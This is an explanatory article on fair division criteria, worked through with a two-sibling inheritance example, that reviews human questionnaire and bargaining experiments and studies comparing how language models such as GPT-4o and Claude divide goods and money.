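# How Language Models and People Divide Goods and Income: Comparing Fairness Judgements

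## Dividing goods and income fairly: the problem and the criteria

Fair division is the study of how to share goods, money or burdens among people who want different things. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, traces the first formal model to 1948, when the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus described how several people could share a cake, which can be cut anywhere. Most of the things families and flatmates argue over can't be divided this way. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing their late mother's piano, desk and painting. Each would like all three, but Ann likes the piano best and Ben the desk. They could try to end up equally satisfied, look for a division in which neither would prefer the other's share, or give each object to whoever values it most. Even with only three objects, these aims can lead to different divisions.

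Software already handles problems of this kind. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, list Course Match, which allocates courses at the Wharton School, and the website Spliddit, which has calculators for dividing rent, taxi fares and goods. More recently, researchers have given division problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and compared their answers with people's. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods and money among others. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models whether their own share was acceptable. Both studies aim to identify distributional preferences, meaning how a person or a model ranks different ways of sharing among several people, as far as their choices or judgements reveal it.

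### People, goods and money

In Hosseini and Khanna's notation, an instance has a set N of n people, a set M of m indivisible goods, and sometimes a sum of money P. Person i assigns a value vᵢ(g) to each good g. The numbers below for Ann and Ben come from a two-person instance that Hosseini and Khanna built, with the furniture added.

| | Piano | Desk | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
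| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Values are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Ben, for example, values the desk and the painting together at 65. Additivity rules out goods whose value depends on what else a person has. Hsu gives the example of dog food, which is useful to somebody who has a dog and a nuisance to somebody who has only a cat.

A division gives each person i a bundle Aᵢ and possibly some money pᵢ, where no good goes to two people and the payments add up to at most P. Person i's utility is then the value of the bundle plus the money:

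uᵢ = vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ

A list such as (45, 40) means that Ann's utility is 45 and Ben's is 40. Hosseini and Khanna allow the divider to leave some goods unassigned, whereas Han and colleagues require every good to go to someone. This difference determines which criteria a division between Ann and Ben can meet.

### Equality, the worst-off person and the total

Start with equal satisfaction. Let Δ be the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person:

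Δ = maxᵢ uᵢ − minᵢ uᵢ

A division is equitable (EQ) if no other division has a smaller Δ, and perfectly equal (EQ*) if Δ = 0. If Ann gets the painting, Ben gets the piano and nobody gets the desk, each sibling has a payoff of 35. This division is perfectly equal, but it wastes the desk. If the siblings had to divide every item between them, the smallest possible Δ would be 20, with payoffs of (45, 65) or (55, 35).

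Rawlsian maximin (RMM), named after the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible by selecting the division with the largest minᵢ uᵢ. Here Ann gets the piano and Ben gets the desk and the painting, for payoffs of (45, 65). No division has a minimum above 45, because no single object is worth more than 45 to Ann and she would need at least two to get more. Ben would then get at most one object, and his favourite is worth 40 to him.

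Utilitarian welfare (USW) is the sum of utilities, Σᵢ uᵢ, and a division meets the criterion if it maximizes that sum. With additive values, it is enough to give each object to whoever values it most. Ann takes the piano (45 against Ben's 35) and the painting (35 against 25), and Ben takes the desk (40 against 20). The payoffs are (80, 40), for a total of 120.

A much weaker standard is Pareto optimality (PO). A division is Pareto optimal if no other division gives somebody more utility without giving anybody less. The equal division (35, 35) fails, since both siblings do better at (45, 65). Every division with the largest possible total utility passes, because giving one person more without giving anyone less would raise the total. The division in which Ann gets everything also passes, because any change that helps Ben leaves her with less. Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't limit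 inequality. Fairness criteria need a safeguard against waste because, as Hsu points out, throwing away every good would eliminate envy and close the gap in utility completely.

EQ, RMM and USW all require one point of utility to Ann to be comparable with one point to Ben. If we doubled all of Ben's numbers, as if he felt everything twice as strongly, the equal division of (35, 35) would become (35, 70). In the original table each sibling's values add up to 100, which at least puts them on a common scale. Hosseini and Khanna acknowledge that researchers have no agreed account of people's real utilities. They use the model only to classify the divisions that people and programs propose.

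Inequality aversion is the willingness to give up some of one's own payoff, or some of the total, to reduce the gap between people's payoffs. People often show it in questionnaires by favouring equal payoffs.

### Envy and fair shares

The remaining criteria need no comparison between Ann's feelings and Ben's. Each person looks at the whole division through their own values only. A division is envy-free (EF) if nobody values another person's bundle above their own, so that for every pair of people i and j

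vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) + pⱼ

If Ann gets the piano, Ben gets the desk, and neither gets the painting, the payoffs are (45, 40). Ann would get only 20 from Ben's desk, and Ben only 35 from Ann's piano, so neither wants to swap. In each of the other three divisions, one person envies the other. At (35, 35), the two are equally satisfied, but Ann has the painting and would get 45 from Ben's piano. At (45, 65), Ann has the piano but would get 55 from Ben's desk and painting. At (80, 40), Ben has the desk but would get 60 from Ann's piano and painting.

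Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) tolerates envy that disappears once a single good leaves the envied bundle. For every pair i and j with envy between them, Aⱼ must contain some good g such that

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)

Ann's envy at (45, 65) passes the criterion because, without the painting, Ben's bundle would contain only the desk, which is worth 20 to her. Amanatidis and colleagues call the criterion fairly weak because the good one has to imagine removing might be as valuable as a house.

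EF and EF1 compare one bundle with another. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, call them comparison-based and set them against threshold-based criteria, under which a share is fair once it is large enough, whatever the others got. The best-known threshold is proportionality (PROP). Each of the n people must get at least 1/n of the value of everything, by their own reckoning:

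vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n

For Ann and Ben, that means 50 each. Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) allows a person to receive less than their proportional share if adding one more good would bring them up to it. Formally, vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(h) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some good h outside the person's bundle.

The maximin share (MMS) sets a different threshold by way of a thought experiment. Imagine that Ann may sort all the goods into n bundles but must then take the worst of them. Her maximin share is the most she can secure:

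MMSᵢ = max over all ways of sorting M into T₁, …, Tₙ of minₖ vᵢ(Tₖ)

A division satisfies the maximin share (MMS) criterion if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ MMSᵢ for everyone, meaning each person values their share at least as much as what they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into piles and receiving the pile they value least. Ann would put the piano in one pile and the rest in the other, which guarantees her 45. Ben would put the desk in one pile and the piano and painting in the other, which guarantees him 40. Parents use a version of this rule when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses.

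The table lists the results, along with one more division that Hosseini and Khanna offered to models as a poor option. No division in the table meets the threshold for proportionality.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Payoffs | Gap | Total | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Desk | (45, 40) | 5 | 85 | EF, EF1, MMS, PROP1 |
| Painting | Piano | (35, 35) | 0 | 70 | EQ*, EF1, PROP1 |
| Piano | Desk, painting | (45, 65) | 20 | 110 | RMM, PO, EF1, MMS, PROP1 |
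| Piano, painting | Desk | (80, 40) | 40 | 120 | USW, PO, EF1, MMS, PROP1 |
| Piano, desk | Painting | (65, 25) | 40 | 90 | PROP1 |

Hosseini and Khanna designed the instance so that no division meets more than one of EQ*, EF, RMM and USW. The division a person or model chooses therefore indicates which criterion they favour, which is not true of most real divisions. When one division is envy-free, best for the worst-off and largest in total, choosing it reveals very little about the reason for the choice.

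### How the criteria relate

If a division hands out all the goods, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Hsu gives the proof for a more general case. If Ann envies nobody, her bundle is worth at least as much to her as each of the n bundles. Summing these n inequalities shows that n times the value of her bundle is at least the value of all the goods, so her bundle is worth at least 1/n of the total. Proportionality in turn implies PROP1, which only loosens the same threshold. It also implies MMS, because the worst of n bundles cannot be worth more than the average bundle.

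EF guarantees PROP only when all the goods are handed out. Ann and Ben's envy-free division (45, 40) leaves the painting on the pavement, and it is not proportional because both fall short of 50. They have no proportional division at all, since each needs at least two of the three objects to reach 50. Every envy-free division must therefore leave something out, because an envy-free division of all three objects would be proportional. Giving Ben the painting as well as the desk would add 25 to his total without reducing Ann's, but it would make her envious. A divider who wants to avoid envy and one who wants to avoid waste will disagree here.

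When two people divide all the goods, PROP and EF are equivalent, because if my share is worth at least half the total to me, yours is worth at most half. With three people, a division can satisfy PROP but not EF. In Hsu's example, three people value three goods at (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1). If each person takes the good they value at 1, everyone has exactly a third of their total of 3, so the division is proportional, but everyone would prefer another person's good. They could swap goods so that everyone gets the one they value at 2.

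EF1 also implies PROP1 when the division is complete, a result that *Temporal Fair Division* (2024) credits to Conitzer and colleagues. Suppose g is the good outside Ann's bundle that she values most. Under EF1, she values each of the other n − 1 bundles at no more than her own bundle plus g, so the value of everything is at most n times her bundle plus n − 1 times g. Dividing by n shows that her bundle plus g reaches the proportional share. The converse fails, as the last row of the table shows. Ben has only the painting, and if he ignored the desk in Ann's bundle he would still prefer her piano, so the division is not EF1. But it satisfies PROP1 for him, because adding the desk to his bundle would raise its value from 25 to 65, above his proportional share of 50. Hosseini and colleagues note that neither PROP nor MMS implies EF1, and EF1 implies neither of them. Equality does not imply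 envy-freeness, as Ann's envy at (35, 35) showed, and envy-freeness does not imply equality.

The stronger criteria cannot always be met. In the standard example, two people divide one good, and whoever goes without envies the other and gets less than half. The problem can arise even when there are more goods than people. Amanatidis and colleagues give an instance with three people and five goods that has no proportional division, because one person considers a single good worth most of the total and the other two need five goods between them when only four remain. Researchers therefore also study relaxed versions. An EF1 division always exists, and people can reach one by taking turns choosing their favourite remaining good. Someone who chose late may envy someone who chose earlier, but the envy disappears if the earlier person's first pick is ignored, because the late chooser then picks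 first in every round. PROP1 divisions always exist too. With more than two people, an MMS division may not exist, though such cases seem to be rare. Hsu cites a test of 48,000 random instances with three to five people, all of which had an MMS division.

Cash can make an uneven division equal and envy-free without anyone having to discard goods. Suppose the flat also contains 20 in cash, and a unit of cash counts the same as a unit of value. If we start from (45, 65) and give all the cash to Ann, both siblings have 65. Each values the other's bundle, including any cash, at 55, so neither envies the other.

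When only money is divided, EF coincides with EQ*, because everyone values a sum of money alike and so nobody is envious only if all the shares are equal. If the total is fixed, RMM also gives the equal split, while USW rates all splits of the full amount equally. Questions about income become hard when the total depends on how people share it. For example, if three people are choosing between the incomes (30, 30, 30), (32, 50, 70) and (20, 60, 100), equality favours the first, maximin favours the second because its minimum of 32 is the highest, and the third has the largest total, 180, but the lowest minimum.

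A single transplant kidney is the opposite case, one indivisible good with many claimants. Giving it to any one patient violates EF and PROP but satisfies EF1, PROP1 and MMS, so none of the five criteria helps a hospital choose. The hospital has to decide by need and merit, which are not among the criteria Han and colleagues study.

### Three tasks and two roles

An experimenter can ask about Ann and Ben in several ways and may get different answers. One way is to have the respondent construct a division from scratch, which tests both the respondent's values and their ability to find a division that fits them. Each of the siblings' three objects can go to Ann, to Ben or to nobody, which makes 27 possible divisions. With three people and six goods there are 4,096. Often only one division is perfectly equal, while several may be envy-free. If the respondent gives an unequal division, the experimenter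 can't tell from the answer whether they wanted equality and failed to find it or never wanted it. The search also quickly gets harder as the problem grows. Amanatidis and colleagues report that even deciding whether an instance has an envy-free division is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance.

Respondents who pick the fairest of four or five finished divisions are spared most of the search for a fair one, so their choice is better evidence of what they value. The choice also depends on the list, since respondents can't select a division that the experimenter left out.

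The least demanding task is to judge a division that somebody else has made. In a sample question from Han and colleagues, the respondent is one of four pirates who share ten items. The pirate values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together, and must say yes or no when asked if the share is acceptable. A quarter of $236 is $59, so the share is proportional, but the pirate cannot check for envy because the question omits how the others split the rest. Judging a share acceptable is also different from judging it the fairest, since a person may well accept a share that they would never have proposed.

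The pirate question also puts the respondent in a particular role. A respondent can be a spectator, who divides among others and receives nothing, or a stakeholder, who receives one of the shares. Experiments with people suggest that the role matters a good deal. In *Spectators versus stakeholders with/without information*, Becchetti, Degli Antoni and colleagues let people choose a rule for distributing rewards after a task. Spectators tended to reward talent once everyone had a minimum, but most stakeholders who could see what they would earn under each rule chose the one that earned them the most. In Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020), *Equity versus Equality*, stakeholders who shared money with anonymous recipients chose divisions between equal shares and shares in proportion to contribution, while those who had met their recipients shared more equally.

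The distinction is smaller for a language model, because the model doesn't receive the trophy or the jacket and its stake exists only as a sentence in the question. Any self-serving answer therefore reflects how the model continues a story about having a stake. That may still be worth knowing if the model is going to bargain on somebody's behalf.

### Asking a language model more than once

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Engineers set the numbers used in these calculations by training the program on a very large body of writing, usually with further training to make it follow instructions. The prompt is the text the experimenter supplies, which here includes the people, the goods, the values and the request.

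A language model computes probabilities for possible continuations, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely continuation, and at 1.0 it draws at random according to the probabilities. Hosseini and Khanna gave each model every instance 100 times at 1.0, which produced a distribution of answers for each model. Han and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever a model offered the setting.

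Comparing percentages does not distinguish differences among people from variation across runs of one model. If 60 of 100 people choose the equal division, that probably means some care strongly about equality and others care about something else. If a model chooses it in 60 of 100 runs, the same program has given different answers to the same prompt.

### What agreement with people can mean

Suppose that 60% of people choose division A and 40% choose division B. One model chooses A every time, and another chooses A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. Which model agrees better with people?

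If agreement means giving people's most common answer, the models tie, because A is the most common answer for both models and for people. Han and colleagues call this modal accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is also the most frequent human one. The measure treats a question that splits people 51 to 49 the same as one on which nearly everybody agrees.

If agreement means matching individuals, the model that always answers A does better than the model that reproduces the 60–40 split. Paired with a random person, the first model matches 60% of the time. The second matches when both answer A, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or when both answer B, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 52%. Han and colleagues call this measure pointwise accuracy, the share of model answers that match those of the person paired with the model. Whenever a share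 p of people, more than half but not all, give the same answer, always giving that answer scores p, and reproducing the split scores p² + (1 − p)², which is smaller. Training a model for pointwise accuracy alone therefore rewards it for ignoring the minority. Without information about the particular person, no model in this example can match more than 60% of the time on average, so a score of 60% might look poor in a table even though it is the best possible.

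If agreement means matching the whole spread of answers, the ranking of the two models reverses. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) call this by its established name, distributional alignment, and one of their measures is the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. It is ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4 for the model that always answers A and 0 for the model that reproduces the split.

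Work on simulated opinion surveys suggests that the method that best matches individual people may not be the one that best matches groups. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million answers to political surveys and compared them with both individuals and whole groups. Making the model give a single permitted answer generally matched individuals best on questions about voting, while asking it to write out a probability for every answer consistently matched groups best. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) similarly reports that language models produced a more realistic variety of answers but predicted individual answers less accurately.

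The percentages a model writes out can differ from the answers it chooses. Liu and colleagues asked three models to predict how particular groups would answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. On average, for 37% of the questions, the answer a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it had to give a single answer. A model may therefore write accurate percentages, such as 60% for A and 40% for B, and still answer B.

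## How people divide goods: the Herreiner and Puppe questionnaire

In 2001, 267 students at the University of Bonn filled in a questionnaire with ten division problems much like Ann and Ben's. *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) reports which divisions the students considered fairest. Hosseini and Khanna later gave the same ten problems to language models, so the students' answers provide the human data for comparing people with models.

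Of the students, 158 came from a mathematics course for first- and second-year economists, 58 from an advanced economics course on theories of distributive justice, and 51 from a law course. They worked alone at the end of a class. Herreiner and Puppe asked them to imagine that the people in each instance had come to them for a fair division, and invited them to explain each choice briefly. The students could give each good to one person or throw it away, and were told that nobody could swap goods afterwards and that no answer was correct or incorrect.

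In eight of the instances, the students were spectators and constructed their own division. In instances 9 and 10, they imagined being one of the three recipients. The goods had letters for names, and each recipient's values added up to 100, as Ann's and Ben's do.

Most of the instances contain a deliberate conflict. In instances 1 and 4, handing out every good makes somebody envious and widens the gap between payoffs. Instances 2, 6 and 9 have a perfectly equal division that is wasteful. Instance 3 has two divisions with identical payoffs, only one of which is envy-free. In instance 5, one division does well on nearly every criterion but isn't perfectly equal. Instances 7, 8 and 10 include money, which a student could use to reduce either inequality or envy.

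| Instance | To divide | Most common answer | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 goods, 2 people | (49, 48), 70.4%: EF | (49, 53), 23.2%: RMM, USW, PO |
| 2 | 4 goods, 3 people | (45, 45, 45), 26.2%: EQ*, RMM | (47, 48, 43), 26.2%: EF, PO |
| 3 | 5 goods, 3 people | (40, 52, 52), 27.8%: EF, RMM, PO | (40, 52, 52), 12.5%: RMM, PO |
| 4 | 4 goods, 3 people | (32, 33, 32), 64.4%: EF, RMM | (31, 31, 31), 16.5%: EQ* |
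| 5 | 6 goods, 3 people | (52, 48, 51), 50.0%: EF, RMM, USW, PO | (45, 45, 45), 9.3%: EQ* |
| 6 | 4 goods, 3 people | (45, 45, 45), 32.6%: EQ* | (48, 60, 52), 28.1%: EF, RMM, PO |
| 7 | 3 goods, 5 units of money, 3 people | (45, 45, 45), 55.1%: EQ*, RMM, PO | (45, 40, 50), 12.7%: EF, PO |
| 8 | 4 goods, 7 units of money, 3 people | (48, 60, 52) before money, 32.2% | (45, 45, 45) before money, 22.5% |
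| 9 | 4 goods, student and 2 others | (60, 54, 49), 34.1%: EF, RMM, PO | (43, 43, 43), 30.0%: EQ* |
| 10 | 3 goods, 9 units of money, student and 2 others | (44, 36, 44) before money, 74.2% | (53, 36, 25) before money, 11.6% |

The law students did not receive instances 3 and 5, so the percentages there are shares of 216 students.

### Five units of money

Equality and envy-freeness conflict most clearly in Instance 7. Three people share three goods and five units of money, and they value the goods as follows.

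| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Five in six students (223 of 267) gave A to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3, for payoffs of 45, 40 and 45 before the money is added. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45. But person 3 would rather have A than C, because they value A at 50.

Giving the money to person 3 instead produces payoffs of (45, 40, 50) and removes the envy, because C and the money together are worth as much to person 3 as A. Person 2 has the lowest payoff but doesn't want to swap, since A is worth 35 to them and C with the money only 30. Person 1 doesn't want to swap either, since they value each of the other bundles at 30.

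Of the 223 students, 65.9% chose the equal division, which gave the money to person 2, and 15.2% chose the envy-free division, which gave it to person 3. These are 55.1% and 12.7% of all 267 students. Both divisions total 135 and are Pareto optimal, so a dislike of waste can't explain the preference. Instance 10 has a similar structure and produced a similar result. Herreiner and Puppe inferred that people care more about how people's payoffs compare than about whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle.

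That inference seems right for this instance, but it doesn't show that the students were averse to inequality as such. The equal division is also the Rawlsian one, which gives the worst-off person as much as possible. Anyone left without a good would have at most the five units of money, and if each person gets one good, the payoffs add up to at most 135, so somebody must get 45 or less. A student who cared only about the worst-off person would therefore choose the same division as one who cared only about the gap between payoffs.

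### What students gave up for equality

Instance 6 separates those two motives. The equal division (45, 45, 45) is worse for everyone than (48, 60, 52), which is also envy-free and best for the worst-off person. Yet 32.6% of students chose the equal division and 28.1% chose the other. Students are unlikely to have found three payoffs of exactly 45 by chance among the 256 possible divisions, so many of them must have been looking for equality.

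Herreiner and Puppe overstate the difference when they say that students chose the equal division significantly more often. The percentages correspond to 87 and 75 students, and 162 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about two times in five. Another 18.4% chose (48, 40, 52), which is also envy-free. The equal division was the most common single answer, but more students chose one of these two envy-free divisions (46.5%) than chose the equal one.

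Instance 8 repeats instance 6 with two goods relabelled and seven units of money added. The order of popularity reversed, with 32.2% choosing the goods division worth (48, 60, 52) and 22.5% choosing the equal one. The money can narrow the gap between the highest and lowest values in the unequal division from 12 to 6.5, and nearly everyone who chose that division used the money to reduce the inequality. Some students who chose the equal goods division gave each person two units and threw away the seventh. The resulting (47, 47, 47) was the most common complete answer.

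Equality was much less popular when a slightly unequal division gave everyone more. In instance 4, only 16.5% chose (31, 31, 31), while 64.4% chose (32, 33, 32). In instance 5, 9.3% chose (45, 45, 45) and half chose (52, 48, 51). Herreiner and Puppe's *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* (2009) proposes a rule that fits this pattern. People start from the most equal division and, if another division makes everybody better off, move to it unless it is too unequal. The amount of inequality people accept varies from person to person, which makes the rule hard to refute. The rule fits instance 2 less well, because (47, 48, 43) tied for first place even though it gives person 3 less than the equal division does.

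Students also threw goods away. In instance 1, person 1 values the goods at (49, 46, 5) and person 2 at (47, 48, 5). If each person gets one of the first two goods, whoever doesn't get the third will envy the other, and their totals will differ by at least 4. 70.4% of students discarded the third good to reach (49, 48), which is free of envy and almost equal. Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the students wanted to avoid envy or to make the totals more equal.

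The written explanations suggest a simpler possibility. Most of them described a procedure, nearly always giving each person the good they valued most. In instances 1 and 4, this procedure produces the most common answer and leaves one good with no obvious recipient. A student could have discarded that good without thinking about envy or measuring a gap.

Only instance 3 isolates envy. Two divisions give person 1 good A and produce payoffs of (40, 52, 52), but they split the remaining goods differently. Person 1 values person 2's bundle at 27 in one division, and so has no reason to swap, but at 55 in the other. Sixty students chose the envy-free version and 27 chose the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. An earlier working paper, *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2004), reports that only five students gave envy-freeness as their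 reason. It also reports that students who had studied the concept favoured the envy-free version significantly more than the others did, but the 2007 article's test of the same counts found no significant difference (P = 0.35).

So envy-freeness affects people's choices, at least when payoffs alone don't determine them. Hosseini and Khanna counted 43.8% of the human answers across the instances as envy-free, although many of those divisions were also appealing for other reasons.

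The students' answers also varied widely. More than half of the students gave the same complete answer in only three of the ten instances. In instance 2, no model's expected pointwise accuracy could exceed 26.2% without information about the particular student. People tended to prefer equality in these data, but in several instances a large minority, or even a majority, chose something else.

### Unpaid answers and imagined roles

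Respondents gained or lost nothing by answering the questionnaire. This matters less for a spectator, since an arbiter in a real dispute doesn't receive the goods either. Bargaining experiments with real payments also give some reassurance. In Herreiner and Puppe (2007), *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, 204 participants negotiated over networked computers and earned about €9 each on average. One round was almost identical to instance 7, but with eight units of money instead of five. Half of the 16 groups gave person 2 six units and the others one each, so that everyone had 46. No group gave person 3 the extra money needed to remove the envy.

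In another version, the goods alone gave each person 45, and the group had to give five units of money to one person without splitting it, so perfect equality was impossible with those goods. Six of the 18 groups gave the money to the person who would otherwise have been envious, six gave it to person 2 and four to person 1. Even without the option of equality, envy-freeness was only one of several popular answers in this version, though it did better in some other rounds.

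The questionnaire's evidence on self-interest is weaker. Instance 9 has the same structure as instance 6, except that the student would get the 60 in the better-paid division. The share choosing that division rose from 28.1% to 34.1%, but Herreiner and Puppe found no significant difference between the two sets of answers (P = 0.21). In instance 10, 198 students chose a goods division worth 44 to themselves, 36 to player 2 and 44 to player 3. Of these students, 61.6% then gave player 2 eight or nine of the nine units of money. Only 23 kept all nine, although doing so would have eliminated their own envy.

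But these students had only an imaginary stake. Herreiner and Puppe also told them to propose something the other two would find acceptable, and to assume that the proposal would fail unless everyone agreed. Both instructions discourage greed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the self-interested choices of the stakeholders whom Becchetti and colleagues studied.

### Printed values and the choice of students

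A more serious difficulty is that the questionnaire made it very easy to compare people. Unlike real heirs, the students had tables that put everyone's values on one scale, so they could see at a glance that one person's 45 equalled another's.

Herreiner and Puppe had 192 participants bargain in pairs over four goods to test how much knowing the monetary values matters. Some participants saw how much money each bundle was worth to each person, while others saw only how each person ranked the bundles. In one instance where the values were visible, pairs could choose between (45, 45) and (46, 75). Of the 43 pairs that reached agreement, 22 chose the equal division, although both people would have earned more from the other.

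Pairs who saw only rankings still looked for equality, treating a bundle's position in the ranking as a substitute for its value. But in the rounds where the division with the most equal ranks was wasteful, pairs settled on it in only 6 of 186 agreements. Herreiner and Puppe think people accept a difference in rank more easily because it need not mean a difference in money. If so, people are willing to make everyone worse off for the sake of equality partly because they see the values printed. Comparing them with language models is still fair, because the models get the same values, but this limits what we can learn from either set of answers about disputes in which nobody has written the values down.

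The sample is narrow too. Even within one university, Herreiner and Puppe found that law students chose Pareto-optimal divisions more often, while economics students more often chose equal ones. In instance 2, among students who gave one of the two most common answers, 68% of law students and 46% of economics students chose the envy-free division over the equal one. Differences between countries may be larger. In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) questioned students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. The Belgian students were the most inclined to share resources equally, while the Burkinese students gave more weight to innate capacities and the Indonesian students to what people had produced.

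### Needs, tastes and beliefs

The Bonn students also never learned why one person valued a good more than another did. An older experiment suggests that the reason matters a great deal. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Their entrance examination ended with one such question, and they had five minutes to pick the most just division from a list.

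In one version, the numbers described needs. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit. In another, they described tastes. Jones will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In a third, they described beliefs about how much of the vitamin the fruits contain, and the true amounts were unknown. The arithmetic is the same in all three. When Smith's value is 50, giving Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit yields 800 each. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados yields the largest total, with 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith.

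| The numbers describe | Smith's value per fruit | Chose equal payoffs | Chose the largest total | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 82% | 2% | 163 |
| Needs | 20 | 82% | 3% | 146 |
| Needs | 9.1 | 38% | 12% | 52 |
| Tastes | 50 | 28% | 35% | 122 |
| Tastes | 20 | 6% | 47% | 102 |
| Beliefs | 50 | 51% | 7% | 145 |

People compensated Smith for a poor metabolism, but were much less willing to when it would have left Jones with only 2 grapefruit. They hardly compensated Smith for liking fruit less. When the men differed only in their beliefs, 34% gave each of them half of everything, although both men would have preferred other divisions.

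Answers differed even when the reason and the attainable payoffs were the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote a second problem about needs, with two vitamins, in which the men could reach the same combinations of payoffs as before. The share choosing equal payoffs fell from 82% to 37%. One of the five options was missing from that version by mistake, but only 8% had chosen it in the original, so its absence can't account for the drop.

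None of the criteria in the Bonn study can explain such shifts, because they all depend only on the values. The questionnaire described the numbers as the values that people assign to goods, which is closer to taste than to need, yet many students treated them much as the Israeli applicants treated vitamins. It is hard to know what the students had in mind, because the goods were called A, B and C. A finding that people favour equality in these instances shouldn't be applied to cases where the reasons for the values are known.

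### The worst-off person or the gap

People who choose equal payoffs may want to close the gap or to protect whoever has least. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) separates these motives with a task in which participants recruited online played a hotel manager who serves one kind of drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, with the less satisfied guest listed first, the values were (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (2, 12). Someone who wants the smallest gap serves the first drink, and someone who wants the highest minimum serves the second. The third has the largest total, and the fourth has the highest value for a single guest.

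Most tables were less clear-cut, so Gates and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 20 choices. It gives the probability of choosing drink o as

P(o) = exp(θ · F(o)) / Σ exp(θ · F(o′))

where the sum runs over all four drinks. F(o) is the drink's score on each of the four standards, relative to the best score in the table. The weights θ add up to 1, and a larger weight means that the standard does more to explain the person's choices. In the basic version, maximin had the largest weight for 83% of the 36 participants and inequality aversion for only 6%. Weights estimated from half of the participants and half of the tables predicted 72.9% of the other participants' choices on the other tables, against 25% for guessing.

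The preference for maximin weakened when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. In that version, maximin had the largest weight for 48% of participants, and more people favored the largest total or the single happiest guest. When the manager was a robot, maximin had the largest weight for 63%. However, Gates and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the versions they tested.

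These results make it more plausible that many of the students who chose (45, 45, 45) in instance 7 were protecting the worst-off person. They don't explain instance 6, where a third of the students lowered the minimum from 48 to 45 to achieve equality. The tasks differ in two ways that could account for this. The students had to construct a division instead of picking one of four drinks, so some may not have noticed that everyone could do better. Herreiner and Puppe also asked for the fairest division, while Gates and colleagues asked which drink the participant would like to serve, partly because the word "fair" can lead people to think of equality. Someone might well call (45, 45, 45) the fairest division but still choose to hand out (48, 60, 52).

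## Language models dividing the same goods

Hosseini and Khanna put the ten Bonn instances to four language models from 2024: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. Each model answered every instance 100 times, giving 1,000 answers per model to compare with those of the 267 students. Like the students, the models judged the first eight instances as spectators and instances 9 and 10 as imagined recipients.

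The prompt closely followed the questionnaire's wording, and the model could reply in any form. It always explained its decision and often described several divisions as fair. A second prompt therefore repeated the question and the reply, and asked the model to state its chosen division in a fixed format that listed each good and its recipient.

Hosseini and Khanna kept the two steps separate in case the fixed format influenced the choice. Combining them in a single prompt did change the most common answer in three of the ten instances for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. The results below come from the two-step version.

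The study compared the models' answers with the students' using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. For every model and every instance, this probability was below 5%, so no model reproduced the students' spread of answers. But the test doesn't measure how the answers differed. Even a model that always gave the students' most common answer would differ significantly from them, because the students disagreed with one another. In instance 1, where they agreed most, 188 of 267 students gave the same answer, and a model that gave that answer 100 times out of 100 would still differ significantly.

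### Which criteria the answers met

The table gives the percentage of all answers that met each criterion. One division can meet several criteria, so the rows add up to more than 100.

| | EQ | EF | RMM | USW | PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 68.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 54.1 |
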